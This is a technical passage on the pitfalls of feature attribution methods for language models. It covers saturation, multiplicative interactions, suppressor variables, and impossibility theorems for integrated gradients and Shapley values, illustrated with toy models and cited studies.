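The toy model has one number for the cue and one for a function token, say "and". The number $s$ is +1 for "angler" and −1 for "lender", and $m$ is 1 for "and". The target output is the same logit difference as before, "fished" minus "deposited", written $L$ here to keep it apart from $s$:

$$L = 2\tanh(3s)\,m$$

The tanh function rises steeply around zero and levels off at −1 and +1. The cue therefore decides the sign of $L$, which is 1.99 for "angler" and −1.99 for "lender". The function token only scales the signal. We can imagine that without "and" the model would not expect a verb, so neither verb would have an advantage. With only two numbers as inputs, we can calculate every score by hand.

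The two derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s} = \frac{6m}{\cosh^2(3s)}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial m} = 2\tanh(3s)$$

For the "angler" sentence, both inputs are 1 ($s = m = 1$), so gradient × input equals the gradient. The score is 0.06 for the cue and 1.99 for the function token, which is 34 times as high.

Integrated gradients from a zero baseline follow the line on which $s$ and $m$ both equal $\alpha$:

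$$\text{IG}_s = \int_0^1 \frac{6\alpha}{\cosh^2(3\alpha)}\,d\alpha = 2\tanh 3 - \tfrac{2}{3}\ln\cosh 3 \approx 0.45$$

$$\text{IG}_m = \int_0^1 2\tanh(3\alpha)\,d\alpha = \tfrac{2}{3}\ln\cosh 3 \approx 1.54$$

For Shapley values, an absent token counts as zero. $L$ stays at zero until both tokens are present, so the token added second gets the full 1.99, and averaging over the two orders gives each token half. With the "lender" sentence as the baseline, only $s$ changes, so the cue again gets the whole difference.

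| Score | Cue ("angler") | Function token ("and") |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.06 | 1.99 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.45 | 1.54 |
| Shapley values | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Deletion (setting the number to zero) | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| Replacement | 3.98 (by "lender") | 0 (by an equivalent function token) |
| Integrated gradients, "lender" baseline | 3.98 | 0 |

These numbers are all calculated correctly. The function token has a large deletion effect because $L$ vanishes without it. But the token appears in both sentences, so it can't explain the difference between them. Choosing a contrastive target doesn't solve this, since $L$ is already the difference between two logits.

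In the "lender" sentence, gradient × input gives −0.06 for the cue and −1.99 for "and". The word "and" now seems to push towards "deposited" as strongly as it pushed towards "fished" before. Comparing the two maps shows that the sign of the score for "and" depends on the cue, which hints at why the cue itself can score low.

### Saturation

The cue's gradient score is low because the curve is almost flat at $s = 1$. The slope falls from 6 at $s = 0$ to 0.06 at $s = 1$, so most of the rise happens well before $s$ reaches 1. This is called saturation. The input has already had its full effect, so small changes to it barely move the output. Replacing "angler" with "lender" lowers $s$ by 2. Extrapolating from the slope at $s = 1$ gives a fall in $L$ of 0.12, but the actual fall is 3.98.

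A strong cue can even score lower than a weak one. Suppose "hiker" suggests the river only slightly, with $s = 0.3$. Then $L$ is 1.43 instead of 1.99, but the gradient × input score for "hiker" is 0.88, about 15 times the score for "angler".

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, reported this flatness in an early language model, an LSTM (a recurrent network that reads one word at a time). They took 20 passages, multiplied the embeddings of the first ten words by a factor between 0 and 1, and plotted the probability of the next word. In all but one case, the probability started near zero, moved around in the middle, and was flat by the time the embeddings reached their actual values. For the phrase "the shareholders claimed more", the model gave "than" a probability of 0.53, and the two methods scored the words as follows:

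| Word | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.0007 | −0.1814 |
| shareholders | −0.0021 | −0.1363 |
| claimed | 0.0054 | 0.1890 |
| more | −0.0009 | 0.6609 |

In English, "than" often follows "more", but when the model had to predict "than", the gradient for "more" was close to zero and slightly negative. In a second example, the model had to predict the company name "ual", which had already occurred once in the sentence. The plain gradient ranked the preposition "after" first, while integrated gradients gave the earlier "ual" the highest score, about twice that of "after".

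These are two examples, and the case against the gradient rests on what English speakers expect of "more" and "than". Sundararajan and colleagues didn't report what happened when they removed either word. The softmax probably doesn't explain the small gradients in the first example, because a probability responds most strongly to its own logit when it is near 0.5. The flatness probably arose earlier in the network. In an image classifier, the same team found that pre-softmax scores and intermediate-layer activations also levelled off. For a photograph of a camera, most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it, and when the team blacked out those areas, the classifier's probability for "reflex camera" rose slightly, from 0.994 to 0.997.

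One hypothesis is that gradients for important features are large early in training and shrink once the network has learned those features well. This would explain why a well-trained network can be flat even though networks learn from gradients. If the hypothesis is right, the words a model has learned to rely on most would be especially prone to low gradient scores.

*Locally Aggregated Feature Attribution on Natural Language Model Understanding* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposes borrowing scores from similar texts. In its example, the gradient may give a low score to the memory size in a description of a computer, so the method adds the average scores that similar words receive in comparable descriptions. This could help when the word saturates the model in only some of the texts. It would do little for "angler" if "fisherman" and "trout" saturate the model just as much. Second-order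 corrections, which also use the curvature at the actual input, belong with the gradient estimates made inside the network.

### Multiplication by another input

Saturation explains why "angler" scores 0.06 but not why "and" scores 1.99. If we remove the S-shaped curve and use $L = 2sm$, gradient × input gives both tokens a score of 2. The derivative with respect to a multiplier is the signal it multiplies, so the score for "and" is as large as the whole signal from "angler".

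The product also explains why integrated gradients only partly correct the cue's score. The path from zero passes through the steep part of the curve, but $m$ is still small there because it grows together with $s$. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the curve has a slope of about 5.5, which $m$ reduces to 0.55. By the time $m$ is close to 1, the curve is flat. More steps along the path don't change this, but a different baseline does. If only the cue starts from zero and "and" keeps its actual value, the cue's score is 1.99.

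Transformers contain many such products, because attention weights multiply the information from each position, and other tokens help set those weights. A token that influences a weight can score high without supplying any of the information. Experiments would have to test whether function tokens do this in real models.

### Two cues where one would do

To represent the earlier sentence with both "angler" and "rod", we can add up the two cues before applying the curve:

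$$L = 2\tanh\big(3(s_1 + s_2)\big)\,m$$

With both cues at +1 and $m = 1$, $L$ rises only from 1.99 to 2.00, but the scores change a great deal.

| Score | Each cue | Function token |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | below 0.001 | 2.00 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.12 | 1.77 |
| Shapley values | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| Deletion | 0.01 | 2.00 |

All four methods now rank "and" above both cues. Even deletion, which doesn't rely on premise 2, gives each cue a score of only 0.01, because the other cue remains. Removing both cues lowers $L$ by 2.00, and so does replacing just one with a money cue, because the two cues then cancel. A word with a negligible deletion effect can therefore still have a large replacement effect.

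Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that deleting a feature can produce a small or a large change, depending on whether the feature combines with the others through "or" or through "and". When the input has one cue and one function token, the toy model needs both, and their deletion scores add up to 3.98, twice the value of $L$. The deletion scores of the two redundant cues add up to only 0.02. Integrated gradients always add up to the right total, but a single number per token can't show that two words are interchangeable. The 2016 paper lists this as a limitation of all such scores. It adds that when two features usually occur together, a model can put its weight on either. A low score for "rod" may therefore reflect an arbitrary outcome of training.

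### Routes that cancel

A token's information can reach the output by several routes through the layers, and the gradient with respect to its embedding is the sum over all of them. Suppose one route contributes $3s$ and another subtracts $s^3$:

$$L = 3s - s^3, \qquad \frac{dL}{ds} = 3 - 3s^2$$

At $s = 1$ the slopes of the two routes are 3 and −3, so the gradient is zero. Yet $L$ is 2 for "angler" and −2 for "lender", which makes the deletion effect 2 and the replacement effect 4. Both routes respond strongly to a small change in the cue, and neither is saturated, but their responses cancel at this point.

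If the routes cancelled everywhere, as $3s$ and $-3s$ do, deleting or replacing the token would also have no effect. A score of zero would then correctly describe the token's total effect, although blocking one of the routes inside the network would change the output.

### When the model is confident

The choice of target output can flatten the gradient even if nothing else in the network does. For a predicted token $v$ with logit $z_v$, the log-probability and the log-odds are

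$$\log p_v = z_v - \log \sum_u \exp(z_u), \qquad \log\frac{p_v}{1-p_v} = z_v - \log \sum_{u \neq v} \exp(z_u)$$

The first sum includes $v$ itself and the second does not. Differentiating with respect to $z_v$ therefore gives

$$\frac{\partial \log p_v}{\partial z_v} = 1 - p_v, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial z_v} \log\frac{p_v}{1-p_v} = 1$$

When the model gives "fished" a probability of 0.99, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the word's logit is only 0.01, while the derivative of the log-odds is 1 at any probability. The derivatives with respect to the other logits differ by the same factor, so the full gradient of the log-probability is $1 - p_v$ times that of the log-odds.

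Under gradient × input, a score based on log-probability equals the score based on log-odds multiplied by 1 − p, where p is the probability of the predicted token. This factor is the same for every input token, so it can't change their order in a map for a single prediction. It can change their order when someone adds up the scores for several predicted tokens. Suppose the model writes "fished" with a probability of 0.99 and the next word with a probability of 0.3. Measured by log-odds, "angler" scores 5 for "fished" and "the" scores 1 for the next word, and each scores zero for the other prediction. Measured by log-probability, these scores shrink to 0.05 and 0.7. "The" now has the higher total, because the score for "angler" came from a word the model was almost certain to write.

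Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found a large effect of this kind in data attribution, the task of identifying which training documents taught a model something. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value, so they knew which documents contained each fact. Many attribution methods compare the parameter gradient for a question with the parameter gradient for a document, which is an average over all the document's tokens. With the usual training loss, the negative log-probability, each token's gradient is scaled by $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token, so the tokens the model has learned best count least.

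In one setting with 50 documents for each fact and as many distracting documents in total, the simplest gradient method recovered 1% of the right documents. On its own, switching from the usual loss to the log-odds raised this to 35%, while averaging only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised it to 30%. Together, the two changes raised it to 100%. Across six methods, the combination improved recall by 35 to 72 percentage points on average. In one document, the usual loss gave its highest scores to irrelevant item names, while the log-odds gave higher scores to the words stating the answer. The document moved from rank 1,499 to rank 12 out of 1,500.

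Yu and colleagues also removed the top-ranked documents from an existing benchmark and retrained the model. With TRAK, an established method, the resulting loss of accuracy grew from 8% to 40% after the switch to log-odds. This is good evidence that the confidence factor can hide real causes. But the tokens in these experiments are predictions in the training documents, each with its own probability, so the result applies to an input map only where the map also combines several predictions, as it does for a long answer.

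### Inputs that carry no information about the answer

Conversely, an input can score high although it contains no information about the right answer, even in much simpler models. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) begin with a signal $z$ that is either +1 or −1. The first input is the signal plus noise, $x_1 = z + \eta$, and the second is the noise alone, $x_2 = \eta$. A model that computes $x_1 - x_2$ recovers the signal perfectly, but a model given only $x_2$ could do no better than chance. Statisticians call an input like $x_2$ a suppressor variable, because it helps suppress noise in another input.

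With $z = 1$ and $\eta = 3$, the inputs are 4 and 3 and the output is 1. Gradient × input gives scores of 4 and −3. With zero as the reference, integrated gradients, Shapley values and deletion give the same scores. The model is linear, so its slope is the same everywhere and premise 2 holds exactly. The estimate of a real change's effect is already correct, so improving it won't remove the suppressor's score.

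In a more general version, both inputs contain correlated noise, with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. In the best linear classifier, the suppressor's weight is $|c|\,s_1/s_2$ times as large as the informative input's. If the correlation is 0.8 and the noise in the informative input has three times the standard deviation, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large. Wilming and colleagues derived the scores of a dozen or so methods for this case, and most assign importance to the suppressor. The exceptions use statistics of the data. One scores each input by its covariance with the model's output, which is zero for the suppressor.

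Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a medical example. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, however, so a good model corrects for age and its output depends on both. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, use a patient who eats breakfast before a glucose test for diabetes. They assume that

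$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

where $G$ is the measured glucose, $C$ the carbohydrates eaten, $Y$ is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise, and $U$ is noise. After a small breakfast with $C = 20$, we expect a reading of 93 without diabetes and 133 with it, so a reading of 135 points to diabetes. After a large breakfast with $C = 110$, we expect 129 and 169, and the same 135 points the other way. Shapley values consequently give a large breakfast a negative score, as if it protected against diabetes.

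The same thing can happen in text. In "After a large breakfast, her glucose was 135", the first four words are unrelated to whether the patient has diabetes, but a competent model should use them to lower its estimate of the risk. A map that gives "breakfast" a high score would look suspicious to a doctor who expects the model to rely on signs of disease.

### Error or correct report

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes two senses of importance, influence on the model's decision and statistical relation to the correct answer, and argues that only inputs with such a relation should count as important. Haufe and colleagues turn this into a requirement called the statistical association property, under which a method may give an input a nonzero score only if the input is statistically associated with the answer. By this standard, a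 nonzero score for a suppressor is an error, and *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) treats it as one. A nonzero score for the function token in the toy model would also be an error, since the token is present whichever answer is right.

Haufe and colleagues base their case on how people use the scores. Someone looking for causes of a disease, or checking whether a model relies on an accidental feature of its training data, wants to know which inputs are related to the answer. Deletion tests can't identify those inputs, because removing a suppressor makes predictions worse, just as removing an informative input does. They even question whether a model always "uses" an input that has a nonzero weight. In their example, $x_1 = y - x_2$ and the model computes $x_1 + x_2$, which is always $y$. With $y = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, $x_1$ is −2. If $x_2$ changes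 to 4 in the world, $x_1$ changes to −3 and the output remains 1.

But if someone types 4 into the model and leaves $x_1$ at −2, the output rises to 2, and the score describes this change correctly. The two cases differ in what else changes with the input, which a causal claim has to specify anyway.

The proposed requirement also has a problem when words are informative only in combination. Consider the four reviews "good", "not good", "bad" and "not bad", all equally frequent. Half of the reviews containing "good" are positive, as are half of those containing "bad" and half of those containing "not". No single word is associated with the answer, so a method that satisfies the requirement has to give every word a score of zero, even though the words together determine the answer. Martin and Haufe acknowledge that scoring inputs one at a time misses such combinations. Their own version of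 Shapley values evaluates each input while setting the others by intervention, and it gives breakfast no importance for diabetes. That is correct about breakfast and diabetes, but it would be wrong as a description of a model that corrects for breakfast.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice depends on the application, and compares credit decisions with biological discovery. A loan applicant needs to know how the lender's model responds to what she enters. A biologist wants to learn about cells, and has little interest in how a model removes measurement noise. When the question is what drives a language model's output, a suppressor's high score is correct, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the word contains evidence for the answer.

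A high score on an uninformative input doesn't prove suppression, though. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on three versions of a set of cat and dog photographs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. The first classifier relied on the watermark, since its AUROC (a measure of accuracy on which 0.5 is chance) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer a clue. Yet five attribution methods highlighted the watermark about equally for all three classifiers. Whether a test image had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in the scores, while the version of the training data explained at most 3%. The attribution maps resembled the output of a simple edge-detection filter.

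Some of that highlighting may have been correct. The classifier trained without watermarks did slightly worse on images that had one (an AUROC of 0.87 instead of 0.90 on the balanced set), so the watermark did affect its output. But the methods barely distinguished a classifier that depended on the watermark from one whose performance it slightly reduced. The same percentages may not hold for text, which has no edges to detect.

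*GECOBench* (2024) applied the association requirement to BERT, a language model trained to fill in masked words, using sentences with controlled gendered words. Gender biases that BERT retained from its original training affected the saliency scores, and retraining parts of the model reduced the effect. So some of the scores that were errors by the benchmark's standard probably reflected associations BERT had learned.

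The distinction matters in practice when the input is a protected attribute such as sex. Suppose a hiring test underrates one group by 3 points, and a model adds those points back for members of that group. The model's output then depends only on ability, but group membership gets a high score in every saliency map. If an auditor takes that score as evidence of discrimination and has the attribute removed, the model is left with the raw test result, and members of that group lose 3 points.

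## What the formal guarantees of attribution methods establish

In the toy model with one cue and one function token, integrated gradients gave the cue 0.45 and the function token 1.54, although the cue determines which verb the model prefers. The calculation is correct, and the scores satisfy every axiom that Sundararajan and colleagues used to defend the method. An axiom here is a rule that a scoring method must follow for every model. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not think of an experiment that separated the faults of an attribution method from those of the model or the altered inputs. As the toy model shows, the axioms do not guarantee the causal reading, so researchers still have to test its premises for each model.

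### Completeness and linearity

Let $\phi_i(S)$ be the score of token $i$ for the target output $S$, with actual input $x$ and baseline $x'$. A method is complete if the scores always add up to the difference in output between the two:

$$\sum_i \phi_i(S) = S(x) - S(x')$$

It is linear if, for any two outputs $S_1$ and $S_2$ and any numbers $a$ and $b$,

$$\phi_i(aS_1 + bS_2) = a\,\phi_i(S_1) + b\,\phi_i(S_2)$$

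Integrated gradients and Shapley values are both linear and complete as long as the baseline stays the same. For integrated gradients, completeness also requires that the output have no jumps, which is why the sums were wrong in Nguyen's mixture-of-experts model. Gradient × input and deletion scores are linear but not complete, and the gradient norm is neither.

Completeness seems to support a causal reading because it requires the tokens' scores to sum to a causal effect, the change in output when the actual input replaces the whole baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues justify the baseline in causal terms too, arguing that people assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the supposed cause. Completeness also handles the simplest case of saturation. In their example, the output rises from 0 to 1 and stays flat once the input reaches 1. At an input of 2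 the gradient is zero, but a complete method with a baseline of 0 must give the only input a score of 1.

Linearity makes scores easy to combine, which is why Yin and Neubig could obtain contrastive scores by subtraction. To get a causal result from the two properties, we need one more axiom, which Sundararajan and colleagues call Sensitivity(b): a token that the function does not depend on scores zero. Suppose the output is a sum of separate functions, one per token, so that $S(x) = \sum_i f_i(x_i)$. The three axioms then leave only one possible score:

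$$\phi_i(S) = f_i(x_i) - f_i(x'_i)$$

This is exactly the effect of replacing token $i$ with its baseline counterpart. The same holds for any model if the input and the baseline differ in a single token, because by completeness that token's attribution then equals the whole difference in output.

Neither case covers a language model with an all-zero baseline. The tokens interact and all differ from the baseline, so completeness fixes only the sum of their attributions. A method that always gave the whole difference in output to the first token would satisfy both equations above. Sensitivity(b) rules out that method but still allows many ways of dividing an effect that tokens produce jointly.

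Uniqueness theorems narrow the choice of method by adding axioms. Lundberg and Lee showed that only Shapley values combine completeness, which they call local accuracy, with missingness and consistency. Missingness requires a score of zero for absent features. Consistency requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) restates this result with full proofs. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives similar uniqueness results for integrated gradients. One of its sets of axioms consists of linearity, completeness, symmetric monotonicity and Sensitivity(b), there called "dummy".

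Two methods can each be the only one that satisfies its own set of axioms and still disagree, as integrated gradients and Shapley values do for the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$. Janzing and colleagues point out that the basic axioms permit integration along any path from the baseline to the input, and any weighted average over such paths, which includes both methods. A preference for one or the other therefore rests on the additional axioms. These concern fairness between features or behaviour under changes to the model, and none of them requires a score to equal the effect of changing one word.

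### Questions about nearby inputs

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what a user can infer from complete and linear scores about a model's behaviour near the actual input, where one feature changes by at most $\delta$ in either direction. In the paper's recourse task, a rejected loan applicant may want to know whether the output rises or falls with her income. In its spurious-features task, a developer may want to know whether an image classifier reacts to a watermark at all.

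They treat each question as a hypothesis test. For the watermark, the null hypothesis is that the model is constant in that feature near the input, and the alternative is that it varies significantly. The user sees only the scores and follows some rule that rejects the null hypothesis with a certain probability. Specificity is the probability that the rule keeps a true null hypothesis, and sensitivity is the probability that it rejects a false one, each taken for the least favourable model in the class. Someone who ignores the scores and tosses a biased coin has a specificity of exactly 1 − sensitivity. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no rule based on complete and linear scores can guarantee more than that:

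$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

The theorem requires continuous inputs and a class of possible models that includes piecewise linear functions, which are made of straight segments. Networks with the common ReLU activation meet the second condition. The baseline must also lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood.

An example with one input shows why the theorem holds. Let the baseline be 0, the input be 1, and the neighbourhood be the interval from 0.8 to 1.2. The table describes four invented models whose outputs follow straight lines between the listed points. Because there is only one input, any complete method must return the output at 1 minus the output at 0.

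| Model | Output at 0 | At 0.8 | At 1 | At 1.2 | Score | Behaviour near the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | flat |
| B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | rising |
| C | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | falling |
| D | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | rising |

Models A, B and C have the same high score and the same output at the actual input, but a small increase in the input leaves A's output unchanged, raises B's and lowers C's. Model D gives the same outputs as B at and around the actual input, but its score is zero. An input can therefore have a high score without any local influence on the output, or a score of zero despite a strong local influence.

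The general proof follows the same steps:

1. Consider only models that are sums of separate functions, one per feature. Completeness and linearity, which Bilodeau and colleagues define for such sums, fix each score as the function's value at the input minus its value (or average value) at the baseline.
2. Choose any behaviour for one feature near the input. Because the baseline lies elsewhere, the function can still bend on the way there and produce any desired score.
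3. Build one model for which the null hypothesis is true and another for which it is false, with identical scores for every feature. The user's rule cannot distinguish them, so it rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability $r$ for both. It is right with probability $1 - r$ about the first and $r$ about the second, so specificity and sensitivity cannot add up to more than 1.

This argument does not apply to the plain gradient, because the gradient is not complete. At the actual input it is 0, 5, −5 and 5 for the four models, which is correct each time, and Bilodeau and colleagues confirm that it can be used to answer questions about a sufficiently small neighbourhood. But it guarantees nothing about a move as long as the one from "angler" to "lender".

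### Trained networks and direct queries

The theorem would matter little in practice if training never produced functions like C and D, so Bilodeau and colleagues repeatedly trained neural networks to high accuracy on real data. They computed SHAP values and integrated gradients, then compared the conclusions a user would draw from them with how the networks actually behaved. On a wine-quality dataset, they tested conclusions about whether the output increased or decreased with a feature. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, they tested conclusions about whether the output varied at all. The sensitivity and specificity of these conclusions were close to what random guessing would give.

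Some tests were right more than half the time, but they were no more accurate than always guessing the more common answer. If 80% of the features in a sample are locally flat, for example, always guessing "flat" is right 80% of the time without using the scores. These experiments make it hard to dismiss the theorem as applying only to contrived functions. However, they used wine data and photographs, not text, and both questions were about small changes.

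The proposed remedy is to evaluate the model at other inputs. To find out whether an output is constant near an input, a user draws random values of the feature from the neighbourhood and runs the model on each. If the output is constant there, every run gives the same result, so the specificity is 1. The sensitivity approaches 1 as the number of runs grows, if there is a limit on how steeply the output can change.

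Suppose the output changes by at most 5 per unit of the input, and somewhere within 0.2 of the actual input it differs from its original value by at least 0.2. It must then differ from the original value on at least a tenth of that neighbourhood. The chance that 50 random points in the neighbourhood all miss this region is at most 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Integrated gradients can use 50 or more evaluations without establishing whether the output changes this much near the actual input, though it scores every feature at once.

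The natural neighbourhood of a word in a prompt is a list of alternative words. Running the model once with each alternative measures the effect of each replacement directly, without inferring it from a saliency score, but it doesn't measure the effects of words missing from the list.

### What a user may already know

The theorem applies to a user who knows only the scores and that the model belongs to a rich class. More knowledge can make the same scores informative. In a linear model the slope is the same everywhere, so dividing a score by the distance from the baseline gives the slope, and with it the exact effect of any change. A weaker assumption, that the output never changes direction between 0 and 1.2, would rule out models C and D. A score of 2 would then rule out a falling output, but it still wouldn't distinguish the flat model A from the rising model B.

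Researchers would first have to establish such an assumption for a language model. The theorem doesn't show that a particular trained model's scores are wrong. Those scores may track the model's local behaviour closely, and a researcher can check this by comparing them with the results of direct queries on a sample of inputs. The evidence would then come from the comparison rather than from the axioms.

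Choosing the baseline well is a stronger reply because it changes what the scores measure. With the "lender" sentence as the baseline, the score of "angler" is the full effect of replacing "lender" with "angler", however strongly the tokens interact. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline with an output near zero, so that the scores add up to roughly the output. That makes the total easier to interpret but doesn't ensure that the baseline is the alternative a reader has in mind.

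Even with the right baseline, a score only compares the input with that baseline. Two models could produce the same outputs for "angler" and "lender" but completely different outputs for "fisherman". The theorem assumes continuous inputs, so it doesn't formally cover this case, but its reasoning carries over to separate words because a score that depends only on the outputs for two words doesn't constrain the output for a third.

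Bilodeau and colleagues also argue that understanding a model is not a well-defined aim without a concrete task. Some tasks, such as finding the relevant sentences in a long prompt, don't depend on local behaviour. Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace on this task by measuring how often its high-scoring tokens belonged to the relevant sentences. Success here is compatible with the theorem because the task doesn't require inferring from the scores what a small change to a token would do.

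### Recourse against robustness

Other theorems don't depend on completeness or linearity. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, consider people who want to change a model's decision and can alter their input by at most a distance $\delta$. A method is recourse sensitive if, whenever some input within that distance improves the output enough, its scores give a direction towards such an input. A method is robust if its scores vary continuously with the input, without jumps. The paper proves that, for any reasonable measure of improvement, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and robust.

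A continuous attribution score can fail to show a user which way to change an input, even for a model as simple as $f(x) = x^2$. Suppose the user wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can move $x$ by up to 2 units. Moving left works from any $x \le 0.75$, and moving right works from any $x \ge -0.75$. Below −0.75 only moving left works, so the score must be negative, and above 0.75 only moving right works, so it must be positive. Because the score is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between, where it gives no direction even though moving either way would work.

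Fokkema and colleagues illustrate the problem with an automated check of profile pictures. The check squares the difference between the average brightness of the person and that of the background, and rejects the picture if the result is too low. For one rejected picture, the gradient methods gave every pixel a score of zero. A squared difference has zero slope only when the difference is zero, so the two brightness levels must have been equal. Either darkening or brightening the background would have made the picture acceptable, but a user could not have learned this from the zero scores.

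Using an attribution score to decide which way to change an input is demanding. A score from integrated gradients describes a difference from the baseline, and the method's developers never presented it as a direction in which to move. In one of Fokkema and colleagues' examples, the output is a bell-shaped curve with its peak at the baseline. Integrated gradients give a negative score on both sides of the peak, correctly, because the output is lower there. But a user who wants to lower the output further would read the negative sign as "move left", which is wrong for someone far to the right of the peak.

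The theorem also implies that a saliency map can change suddenly without the method being faulty, though people often treat such a change as a sign of a fault. For example, a user at the centre of a circle who wants the shortest way out can go in any direction, but the best direction reverses as the user moves from one side of the centre to the other. An explanation that jumps there is accurate. Fokkema and colleagues still consider unnecessary jumps undesirable, but they put recourse first because it is the main goal of such an explanation. They suggest that listing several possible changes instead of one could avoid the conflict. They also prove that an explanation can provide recourse without jumping when the acceptable inputs form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two acceptable inputs contains only acceptable ones. Each rejected input then has a single nearest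 acceptable one, but few realistic models meet this condition.

### Rankings of correlated features

A third result concerns differences between models trained on the same data. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by three independent researchers, prove that no ranking of features by importance can have all of the following properties:

- Faithful: if one feature has a higher importance score than another in a model, the ranking puts it first.
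- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure can produce.
- Complete: the ranking decides every pair of features. This has nothing to do with scores adding up.

The proof needs one premise about the models, called the Rashomon property. It holds when, for any two features in a correlated group, one model gives more importance to the first and another gives more to the second. A complete ranking has to put one of the two first, and a stable ranking has to keep that order for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof by computer, but the result depends mainly on the premise. They derive the premise for features that play interchangeable roles in the data and for training procedures that favour neither. Correlated features with clearly unequal effects may keep the same order in every trained model.

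In the paper's survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed unstable rankings. Its estimates of how lopsided the importance becomes are less reliable. For boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, the idealised formula predicts that at a correlation of 0.9 the favoured feature is used 5.26 times as often as another in its group. In simulations the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. The paper also mistakenly describes Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but integrated gradients have both.

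The importance scores in this theorem summarise a feature's role across a whole dataset, whereas a saliency map explains one output. More importantly, a faithful and complete ranking can exist for a single deployed language model, and a user who asks only about that model doesn't need the ranking to be stable across retrained models. The theorem matters when someone generalises from one model to others, for example by claiming that language models rely on "angler" more than on "rod" in sentences that contain both. If the words are nearly interchangeable in the training text, the next training run might reverse their order. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the importance scores of at least 25 separately trained models and reporting a tie where the order is inconsistent, though few people could afford to do this for a large language model.

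Correlation causes a different problem when researchers judge scores against the process that produced the data. *Explainability in machine learning* (2026), an article on Bank Underground, a blog by Bank of England staff, reports simulations in which the true drivers of an outcome were known. In many runs, explainability methods ranked one of the top three drivers far too low or outside the top ten, often replacing it with features of little or no true importance. This happened even when the features were only mildly dependent. The article presents this as evidence that such methods obscure what drives a model's behaviour. But a model can predict well from a feature that accompanies the real driver. If it has learned to rely on "rod" and ignore "angler", a score of zero for "angler" is correct, even if the angler is the reason the rod is present.

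## High scores on function words, punctuation and template tokens

A model that relies on "rod" where a reader would look for "angler" could also rely on a word few readers would consider important. Suppose a classifier correctly labels "the great film" as positive, but the saliency map scores "the" higher than "great". *Explanation Bias is a Product* (Kamp, Bakker and Blok, 2025) cites a 2024 survey by Qing Lyu and colleagues that offers two explanations. Either the model relies on function words, or the method doesn't reflect the model's reliance on content words.

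There is also a third possibility. The layers of a transformer move information between positions, so the hidden state at "the" may contain information about "great". A high score could then be correct about the position and still mislead a reader who takes it to be about the word. So a high score on a function token has three possible readings:

- Reliance: the output depends on the token itself, and would change if another token took its place.
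- Storage: the token's position holds information from other words, and later positions use it.
- Artefact: neither the token nor its position has much effect on the output, and the score results from the way the method works.

In a left-to-right model, stored information about "great" or "film" can't explain a high score for "the" in "the great film", because that position can't access later words. For the same reason, a start-of-text marker can't hold any information about the prompt. In BERT, which reads in both directions, any position can hold information about the whole sentence.

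### Embeddings and hidden states

Whether storage can affect a score depends on where in the network the method computes it. Take the running sentence with a comma added, "The angler walked to the bank, and". Suppose an early layer copies information about the angler to the comma, and a later layer moves it from the comma to "and", where the model predicts the next word. In a minimal version of this, $a$ is +1 for "angler" and −1 for "lender", $c$ is 1 for the comma, and the hidden state at the comma is a single number:

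$$h = 3a + 0.5c, \qquad S = h$$

If we multiply the hidden state at the comma by its gradient, the comma scores 3.5. The hidden state at "angler" scores zero in the same layer, because nothing later in the network uses it. At the embeddings, gradient × input gives 3 to "angler" and 0.5 to the comma. The difference comes from the chain rule, which passes the gradient back from the comma to the word that supplied the information:

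$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial a} = \frac{\partial S}{\partial h}\cdot\frac{\partial h}{\partial a} = 1 \cdot 3$$

Attention weights have the same problem as scores from hidden states. In the later layer, "and" attends to the comma, but its attention weights don't show where the comma's information came from. The diabetes study computed its scores from hidden states, so even in the first layer, the score for "Hg" may reflect information from the words before it.

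A score computed at the embeddings should credit the source word, but it doesn't always. The cue can saturate the model, as in the toy model with the tanh curve. The comma can also act as a multiplier, like the function token in that model, because its hidden state helps determine what it attends to.

### A test for the three readings

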